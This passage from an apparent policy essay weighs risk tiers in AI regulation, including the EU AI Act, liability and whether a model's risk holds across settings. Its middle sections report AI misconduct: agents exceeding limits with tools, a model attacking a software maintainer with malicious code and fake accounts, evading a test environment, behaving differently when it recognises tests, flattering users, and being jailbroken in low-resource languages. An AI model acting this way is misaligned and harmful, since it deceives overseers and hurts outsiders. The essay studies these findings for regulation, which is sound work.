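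Ebers also finds little evidence behind the list of high-risk uses. The Commission admitted in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and the Council then proposed further categories with little or no explanation. The Act sets out criteria for changing the list, such as whether a use has already caused harm and whether its effects can be reversed, but Ebers found no document showing how anyone had applied them to the original list. The list can look arbitrary as a result. A tool that finds duplicate entries in a dataset may need an exemption to avoid the high-risk category, while a robot that keeps elderly people company may fall outside it.

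Legislators can reply that they had to act before the data existed. Kolt (2024) calls large AI harms that are hard to predict "algorithmic black swans" and points out that new abilities, and the harms that come with them, can appear suddenly. Statistics support this reply for rare disasters. If each year carries the same independent chance of a disaster, three years without one rule out only an annual chance above 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster, so waiting for that kind of evidence would in practice mean not regulating.

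The reply is much less convincing for hiring or credit scoring. A single large employer can make 10,000 decisions a year, and researchers could have studied such systems before the Commission wrote its list, so the lack of evidence was partly a choice. It also need not be permanent. Ebers himself accepts that nobody can reliably assess a new technology in advance, so he wants regulators to monitor systems and correct the categories as they learn.

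Ebers raises the deeper objection that rules for general-purpose models contradict a risk-based approach, because a provider cannot assess concrete harms without knowing how the model will be used. Bias is an example. Google's Gemini once generated black Vikings and female popes, and this variety of faces was an error in historical pictures but would suit an advertisement. Ebers is right that no test of the model alone can settle such cases, but testers can measure help with weapons in the model itself.

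Ebers also objects that the Act overlaps with other EU laws, so that companies face two sets of similar rules. Legislators have since accepted one of his examples and moved AI in machinery into the machinery law. But some overlap is unavoidable if rights are to hold in every tier. A data protection authority can still protect people when a market surveillance authority has put a system in the wrong category, though a company may find it wasteful to answer to both.

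### Paying for harm afterwards

A legislature could also do without tiers and let courts make whoever caused a harm pay for it. A judge would look at one deployment, with its actual users and safeguards, after it had caused harm, so nobody would have to predict which systems are dangerous. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to be careful even where no regulator has thought of a rule.

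Liability also compensates victims and, as Kaminski stresses, gives them a hearing. Courts and regulators also learn something from each new case about how systems fail. Risk regulation usually offers none of these benefits, and a tier system can even take them away. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal regulation of a medical device blocked injury claims under state law. Saparning's certificate could have a similar but milder effect, since it is meant to prove that a deployer took reasonable care.

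Victims who sue must prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when the system is opaque or several companies contributed. Expert witnesses are also expensive. Kaminski adds that it is hard to hold programmers to a standard of care because they often cannot foresee what a system will do, and that some harms stay hidden for years. In the job-screening example, each wrongly rejected applicant loses 50 units. If a lawsuit costs 500, none of the 100 victims will sue alone, and most will never learn that software rejected them.

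Misuse is harder still, because the person responsible is often a criminal nobody can find. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally ought to bear some of the cost, since they profit from the good uses, but see no legal tool that would make them do so. They point to the principle of the "least cost avoider", which places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) similarly advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. For phishing that may be an email provider, and for a stolen model it is the laboratory.

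Liability works worst against irreversible disasters, because compensation cannot undo deaths and a company can lose no more than it owns. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster costing one trillion added 100,000 to the expected loss. A developer with assets of ten billion could pay only a fraction of the damages, so its expected liability is only 1,000. This gives it about 1% of the financial incentive to take care that the full loss would justify. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers would have to sort developers by risk to set premiums, which would reintroduce a form of tier.

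### Better tiers or none?

Few of these critics would abolish tiers. Ebers calls risk-based regulation "the right approach" in the journal version of his paper and thinks the Commission can repair the Act with guidelines, standards and changes to the high-risk list. Kaminski describes her article as largely diagnostic and suggests drawing on other tools, including liability and conditional licensing.

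The rights campaigners also moved towards improving the tiers. Access Now had rejected a risk-based law, but six months later, in August 2021, its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal a "workable framework" that needed significant changes. In a statement presented in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, 115 organisations asked for a more flexible approach to risk. ECNL, a European non-profit group, had already suggested a compromise in *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), with tiers based on the danger to human rights.

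Most objections to fixed tiers still leave room for some sorting by risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against most tiers for models but allows a list of high-risk uses. Saparning would replace broad labels with individual licences but keep different thresholds for different fields. Paz rejects fixed categories as the basis of regulation but keeps risk assessment as one tool among several. Access Now's original argument rejects tiers most directly, because it would make basic protections independent of them, although the bans it wanted would work much like a top tier. Relying on liability alone would remove tiers completely, but it would leave the public least protected against disasters that no court could remedy.

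## Whether a model's risk stays the same from one setting to another

The dispute over fixed tiers is partly about values and partly about a factual question, which is how much testers can learn about a model in one setting by measuring it in another. Since the start of 2025, researchers have run many experiments that hold the model fixed and change one thing around it. The results seem contradictory unless one separates three things that people call "risk".

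- Ability is what a model can do under good conditions, with the right tools and enough time.
- Tendency is what it actually does in ordinary use, such as whether it breaks a rule to finish a task.
- Harm in use is what happens to people, which also depends on the users, on what the model can reach and on who checks its work.

A model may be able to break into a company's network, refuse nearly every request to do so, and hurt nobody when it does comply because the company has already fixed the flaw. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, using the terms "capabilities" and "propensities".

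### Abilities rise together

A model that does well in mathematics usually also does well in programming and medicine. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a method for explaining many scores by a few hidden quantities, to 156 models and 10 well-known benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reported 79.4% for a snapshot of leading models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reported almost 70%, though it allowed for up to three factors. Because scores are so closely correlated, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

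This is the best evidence for labeling models. A regulator who knows that a model leads in mathematics and programming can reasonably expect it to be good at chemistry too.

A model's score on one benchmark is still only a rough guide to its score on another. If all 10 benchmarks track the common factor equally closely, the 75% figure implies a correlation of about 0.75 between any two, so the scores on one leave about 44% of the variation in the other unexplained. The correlation would also be lower among just the three or four leading models that worry a regulator most than in a pool that runs from weak models to strong ones. These benchmarks also measure a model's capabilities, which don't show how it will behave.

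### The software around the model

An AI agent runs inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and controls what it remembers. Changing the scaffold can matter more than changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The score of o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points.

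Other studies found similar results, though some are small. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a new scaffold changed GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 26.7 points, but each score came from only 15 tasks, so the difference was between 10 solved tasks and 6.

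Models' rankings may change less than their scores when the setting changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each lost 34 points in the comparison above, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which a new scaffold made scores harder to predict but did not change the models' order much. But the evidence is mixed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and found 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, with wide margins of error.

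If models' order is more stable than their absolute performance, a label such as "among the most capable models" is more likely to stay accurate when the software changes than one such as "can break into half of these systems". This favours the EU's moving baseline for its upper tier over the fixed levels in company thresholds. That is awkward for regulators, because a fixed level is closer to what determines the danger.

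Users can also give a model more computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on five benchmarks, along with earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Most of the team work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, typically limit a model to about 64,000 tokens, while this team allowed 5 million. Larger token budgets raised scores substantially on that exam and in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work, but raised them less on some other benchmarks.

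Newer models usually scored higher with the large testing budgets, so a laboratory that never raises its budget may underrate each new model by more than the last. Testers' effort can make a large difference even for a single model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming tasks when testers made little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% when they made a lot.

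### Tools and instructions

A model's tendencies vary more from one setting to another than its abilities do. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests with and without a working transfer tool, for a total of 1,500 runs. Without the tool, Llama never suggested breaking the limit, but with it, Llama made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the payment ambiguously, for example as an internal correction. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%.

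The design partly guarantees this result, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The abstract also reports perfect compliance in conversation for both models, although Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of some kinds of text-only run. The experiment does show that Llama's perfect compliance in conversation did not predict its behavior with a tool.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) avoided the design problem by giving the models tools in every run and changing only their standing instructions. One version told the model to check that an action was authorised, and another urged it to use its tools freely. Over 17,420 runs with six leading models, in fields such as finance and law, the wording changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive.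 Most runs included pressure to misbehave, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In 219 runs with the cautious wording, a model refused in its written answer but still made the forbidden call.

These figures support both sides. A deployer can make an agent much more or less safe by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions, and no label on the model can account for that. But the difference between 21 and 57 points is between models, so a label could at least show buyers which models are less affected by changes in instructions.

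According to *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), agents are less safe when a harmful request comes at the start of a conversation than when it follows a few ordinary tasks. A tester who always begins with the harmful request will therefore get a different result from one who gives the agent ordinary tasks first.

### The person using it

A model can perform much worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was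 worse than the group without a chatbot.

Many users left out symptoms, and many did not act on correct suggestions. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones may ask better questions. A more lasting finding is that scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the chatbots, and simulated patients were only slightly better predictors.

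A skilled user can have the opposite effect. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. They paired participants with similar experience and gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

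| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flaws found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 13 | 3 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 | 2 | Yes |

The agent alone found more flaws than the average person with AI, but it never got into the internal network, while most of the people working with it did. A test of the model alone would have missed its most dangerous use. The AI-assisted group was also less careful, making 505 attempts against forbidden targets compared with 8 in the other group, although four people accounted for most of the 505.

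In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason skill matters. Among the 20 professionals they followed, experts more often broke a task into parts and steered the AI, while novices more often copied its output or handed over the whole job.

### Novices and dangerous biology

The risk that a model will contribute to biological weapons depends mainly on how much it helps someone with little training. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Two studies from that year tested whether novices could use such knowledge and got very different results.

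Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to several leading models. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and about 17% with them. The paper's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, appears to be an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

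In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

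AI may still help novices in a laboratory. The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have detected only a very large effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Still, models from the same period gave a clear advantage in the on-screen study and at most a modest one at the bench, where people also needed steady hands and a feel for the equipment. Today's models are much more capable, and neither study shows how much they would help.

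It is less clear whether the benefit differs between groups of users. Hong and colleagues found no sign that it depended on earlier experience with biology or AI, but they had enough successes to check this for only one task, growing cells.

A model's risk can depend heavily on the language of the request. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English, but with 79% of them in at least one of several less widely used languages. A safety test in English alone would have missed this weakness, which developers have since had three years to work on.

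### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test. If AI models also behave differently when tested, a risk label based on tests may describe their risk in a setting that no customer will use.

Models can often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts of both kinds. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored highest in its family.

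Realistic tests are harder to spot. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding sessions and asked models to pick out the simulation from a pair of transcripts. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time. The models did noticeably better when the simulation gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but a model trying to hide such behaviour would have been best placed to notice the test in those cases.

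Models do not always behave differently when they know they are being tested. In experiments on purchasing agents in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers told models that they were in a test. The median effect on the outcome was zero, and effects on individual models ranged from −4.2 to +9.7 percentage points. In the ordinary question sets of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models said they suspected a test in fewer than 5% of cases. However, Li and colleagues cite studies in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness. The size of the problem therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of test.

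Whether a model's risk stays the same from one setting to another matters most when the behaviour is most alarming. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. It submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped short of an attack when they did.

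| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
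| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The table seems to be good evidence for labels on models, because all eight faced the same scenarios and their rates ran from 0% to 60%, but several details weaken that evidence. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked impractical, so its rate could rise in a setting where attacking is easier. The newer Anthropic models suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might act differently if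 it believed them.

Asking a model about its conduct cannot replace observing what it does. When researchers added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample. Even when explicitly told not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

### Changes after release

The model behind a product can change while the deployer's contract and the product name stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, but that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. The update would have had little effect on a ranking of models by ability,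 but it changed the model's behavior for hundreds of millions of people at once.

Changes to a model can also make it safer. If the simulated results are even roughly right, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1, and a single risk label for the Mythos family would have been badly wrong for one of the two.

Customers can fine-tune a model themselves, and a narrow change can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of flawed programming examples. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the altered model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The fine-tuning used far too little computing power to meet the EU's one-third test for a new model. Checking the data beforehand may not be enough, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October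 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

A risk label is therefore reliable only for the version of the model that was tested, so it should lapse when the provider changes the model and should not automatically extend to a customer's altered copy. Abilities change fairly predictably, so re-testing them after each small update is probably unnecessary, but tendencies can change in a week.

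### Limiting the setting

If the setting affects risk this much, a regulator can try to control the setting. Stix and colleagues propose this for loss of control, which they define as events in which an AI system causes great damage and people struggle or fail to stop it. They argue that thresholds based on a model's abilities and tendencies are not ready for use, because researchers do not agree on which ones would lead to such an event, or at what level. Their playbook would instead limit three things outside the model.

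- Deployment context, in the playbook's narrower sense, is only the task and the environment. An army that uses a model to transcribe old documents runs a different risk from one that uses it to select targets. Stix and colleagues would give special scrutiny to critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself, and would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.
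- Affordances are the means a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code. A deployer should grant one only if the task requires it, after working out what else it would make possible.
- Permissions are what the system may do with those means. An agent might have access to a social media site with permission to read posts but not to publish any. The playbook applies the security principle of least privilege, which means granting the minimum that the task needs.

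For the bank's chatbot, this would mean read-only access to current interest rates and no access to customers' accounts. The chatbot then could not move money, regardless of which model runs it or how the provider updates that model.

To illustrate the effect of such limits with invented numbers, suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1% of 10,000 tasks and its permissions block 99 of every 100 attempts. One attempt succeeds. If an update raises the attempt rate to 5%, five succeed, compared with 500 if there were no limits. The bank could keep the damage small without knowing precisely how often the agent would attempt the action.

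Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment gives this some support. Software that blocked forbidden tool calls reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls. Limits on the setting can thus reduce harm without improving the model, and the harm will return if somebody removes the limits.

Stix and colleagues admit that their limits also make AI less useful, and that companies and governments will face pressure to loosen them. They add that future systems might talk people into granting more access or find a way around the controls. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this is already a concern. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, and Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a person who could approve its code.

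The playbook's purpose also leaves gaps. The approach does little against a malicious user of an open model, because whoever downloads the model sets its permissions. It also doesn't help much when the harm comes from plain conversation. The chatbots in the medical study had no need of special access, yet they left people worse informed than an internet search would have.

### When a label on the model would be enough

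Researchers could test the case for model-level labels by running, say, ten models in ten realistic settings and counting how often a model's tier changes. The scaffold studies come closest, but they measure task success rather than harm. The result would probably differ by type of harm, and much depends on who chooses the setting.

Someone who deliberately misuses a model can choose the setting. A person planning a cyberattack will look for the best scaffold, a large computing budget and the language in which the model is most compliant. The risk therefore depends on the most help the model gives in any setting the attacker can reach, and the average across settings hardly matters. That maximum is much closer to a fixed property of the model than the average is, particularly if anyone can download the model. This is the strongest reply to the argument that safety is not a model property,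 and it applies to weapons and hacking.

A model-level label would be good enough for these harms if models above a threshold gave substantial practical help to several kinds of user, and models below it did not, even with generous budgets. In cybersecurity, the penetration-testing study found such help for a single model. In biology, the on-screen results are consistent with this condition, but the laboratory results are inconclusive. A larger trial with current models would resolve much of the uncertainty. It would need about 700 participants, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%.

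For agents that break rules on their own, a bad test result is much stronger evidence than a clean one. If a model attacks outsiders in 60% of realistic scenarios, a restrictive label is reasonable wherever it runs, until someone shows otherwise. As with rare disasters, a model that completes 300 runs without a violation could still commit 10,000 violations in a million tasks. To earn a "safe" label, a model would need low violation rates across different scaffolds and instructions, in tests it cannot tell from real work, and the tests would have to be repeated after every update. Souly and colleagues have shown that tests this realistic are possible for everyday programming, but their sabotage tests were still recognisable as tests.

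The case for labelling models is weakest for mistakes in medicine, hiring and lending, where the deployer chooses the setting and the harm depends on ordinary users and on how serious an error is, which accounted for much of the thousandfold gap in the three-setting example. A label would be good enough if the models that did best in testing also led to the best outcomes for real patients or applicants. The medical study found almost no link of this kind, so for these uses a trial with the system's actual users is more useful than another benchmark score.

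## Whether systems can be put in the right tier

Even if each system's risk were the same everywhere, someone would still have to put it in the right tier. People can misapply the rules, for example by treating a tool that ranks job applicants as ordinary office software. They can also apply the rules correctly and still arrive at a tier that doesn't match the harm, because legislators defined the category badly.

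### How many systems are high-risk?

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, later applied the draft rules to 106 systems from company departments such as accounting, marketing and personnel. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It thought one system might be prohibited and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been between 18% and 58%.

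appliedAI classified 9 of the 10 personnel systems as high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems as low-risk, but the right tier was unclear for 7 of the 10 systems in accounting and finance. Much of the uncertainty came from undefined terms. For instance, the law requires banks to look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether a bank's software for this worked "on behalf of" the authorities, which would make it a law enforcement system.

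These figures are out of date because legislators changed the rules before adopting them. A larger collection, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), covers 641 systems, including the original 106. But the institute warns that its analysis left out the exemption for minor tasks, so the database probably labels too many systems high-risk.

The most recent count, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German start-ups. The institute could classify 559 of them and found 142 of those (25.4%) to be high-risk. It concluded that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI start-ups.

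That conclusion is less certain than it seems. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted a whole company as high-risk if any of its products was. The start-ups had 2,451 uses of AI, or about 3.9 each. If 7% of those uses were high-risk and spread randomly across the companies, about 25% of the companies would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, so the share of uses should be between 7% and 25%. The lower part of that range is consistent with the Commission's estimate. The institute also left out the exemption.

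The 69 start-ups it could not classify include one that sells software for predicting how batteries will behave. The software's tier depends on whether a customer uses it for a safety function. The institute describes a similar problem with shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it considers the characteristics of individual employees.

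### Do different people reach the same tier?

In the start-up study, five language models each proposed a tier for every use, a program took the majority label, and two human reviewers checked the result. Agreement seems good at first, as the reviewers' final labels matched the majority label for 89.6% of the companies. The reviewers upheld 142 of the 197 high-risk labels and never moved a company up into the high-risk category.

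However, the reviewers saw the machine's label before choosing their own and settled disagreements by discussion, so we don't know how often they would have agreed if they had worked separately. It is also a little suspicious that the models apparently missed no high-risk companies. The models may have been very cautious, or people may tend to accept a plausible "low-risk" label.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts, each working alone, read about two open-source systems and chose a tier for each. All five rated a CV-ranking tool high-risk. For a program that outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts facts about the patient's body, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited, and one could not tell.

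Two systems are far too few to estimate a disagreement rate, and the researchers picked the second one because its classification was open to dispute. The experts were also ethicists rather than lawyers. Still, the difference is big, since a provider can sell a high-risk system but not a prohibited one. Missing information may have been part of the cause. The researchers' own classification software looks for 44 facts about a system and could not find 39 of them in the scanning program's documentation.

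In practice the person choosing the tier will often be a developer or a product manager. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes a study in which 78 employees of a very large company classified their own AI systems, using a web tool that led them through the AI Act's rules. The researchers watched 11 of them. Only half of those who answered a later survey felt confident using the tool by themselves. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and the most common complaint was about product-safety laws outside the Act.

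This study can't measure agreement either, because everyone classified a different system, but it does show how mistakes happen. Several people answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how somebody might misuse their product, when the questions were about its intended use. The term "safety component" also caused problems because it has a different meaning in EU machinery law, so an engineer who knows that law well could confidently choose the wrong tier.

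Language models do reasonably well on written scenarios. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a system built on them identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where different keywords could change the result. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), assistants scored 30 out of 48 on an item whose correct answer was that the case was clearly not high-risk. One answer from GPT-5.5 lost the point because it said the system "would not normally be high-risk" and then added exceptions, although a careful lawyer would answer in roughly the same way.

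These studies suggest that people agree on how to classify typical hiring software but disagree, sometimes badly, about products with several uses or little documentation. None of the studies comes close to the obvious experiment, which would have a few dozen lawyers separately classify the same hundred systems under the Commission's final guidelines.

### Do the tiers match recorded harm?

Ebers complained that the high-risk list had little evidence behind it. Records of actual harm might provide some. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI, and a project at MIT uses a language model to assign each reported incident to one of the Act's tiers. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* classifies 5% of incidents as involving prohibited uses and 26% as involving high-risk ones. An earlier version, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, had 3% and 35%.

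In both versions, most recorded incidents fall outside the two strictest tiers. About half of all incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Defrauding someone with a general video generator is not a use on the high-risk list, however much money the victim loses. This is some evidence that sorting by intended purpose misses a lot of deliberate misuse. Video generators don't necessarily belong in the high-risk category, though, because fraud is already a crime and a conformity assessment would not stop a determined fraudster.

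Legislators can also change these shares even if the harm stays the same. For example, the EU's new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent should move some deepfake incidents into the prohibited category.

Calculating how dangerous each tier is would require dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use, but the database records only incidents. Nobody knows how many times people used hiring software or video generators in the same period.

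The incident count is also very incomplete. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Time that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database. He attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to greater media attention. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a main limitation of such data.

The database probably misses a larger share of incidents in some tiers than in others, which is worse than undercounting them all equally. A deepfake of a politician makes news because everyone can see it, while a wrongly rejected job applicant usually never finds out about the error. Suppose the database holds 1,000 incidents, with 260 from high-risk systems and 690 from the lower tiers. If it captures 1 in 100 high-risk incidents and 1 in 10 lower-tier ones, the true numbers are 26,000 and 6,900. High-risk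 systems would then have caused almost four times as many incidents as the lower tiers, despite accounting for fewer in the database.

Incidents also vary in size. The database combines all reports of one event into a single entry, which might concern one victim or a million. The classification software rates severity in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. But AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* does not claim that the same rating means the same amount of harm in different categories, so the ratings can't simply be added up for each tier.

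### Several meanings of "risk"

Even with better data, it would be unclear what to calculate. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of this definition can reasonably be read in several ways. They add that the Commission has never presented a method for calculating risk.

The probability of harm depends on what counts as an event, such as a single interaction or a whole year of use. It also depends on how one treats missing evidence. A company that tests its system 30 times and sees no harm can report a probability of zero, which is what it observed. A cautious statistician would say the same tests are compatible with any probability up to about 10%, and both readings are standard.

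Severity has no natural unit. Money works for lost property but much less well for privacy or a fair trial, though courts sometimes award money for such harms. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay one man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, partly by studying which rights courts put first when two conflict. A ranking needs no unit, but multiplying a rank by a probability gives no meaningful result.

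A system's tier can depend on how probability and severity are combined. The following example is invented. The first method multiplies probability by severity and requires a result of at least 4. The severity-first method requires a severity of at least 100, and then a probability above 1 in 100,000. The probability-first method requires a probability of at least 10%, and then a severity of at least 5.

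| System | Yearly probability | Severity | Product | High-risk by product? | High-risk by severity first? | High-risk by probability first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 50% | 10 | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loan scoring | 5% | 200 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical plant control | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | No | Yes | No |

Gasiola and colleagues favour the severity-first approach, combined with a balancing test. The regulator would weigh the expected harm without any rules against the benefits of the system's purpose, then weigh how much harm the rules would prevent against the burden they would impose. It would choose the lowest tier that leaves an acceptable risk. This explains some features of the Act that multiplying probability by severity doesn't. Emotion recognition at work, for example, is generally illegal but allowed for medical or safety reasons, although it intrudes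 on the employee just as much in those cases.

Assessing severity first is also practical, because it needs only a rough ranking of harms and saves regulators from estimating tiny probabilities for products that could not hurt anyone much. But it fits the Act less well than Gasiola and colleagues suggest. They read the exemption for minor tasks as a second step that releases systems with a low probability of harm, while the Commission's draft guidelines base the exemption on the kind of task rather than probability.

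### Risk hacking

A company that wants a lower tier can use this freedom to its advantage. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever reading or measurement makes a product look safer. Their most worrying example is a company that counts only harms it has observed. Such a company has a reason to collect as little data as possible, because with no data it can report a risk of zero.

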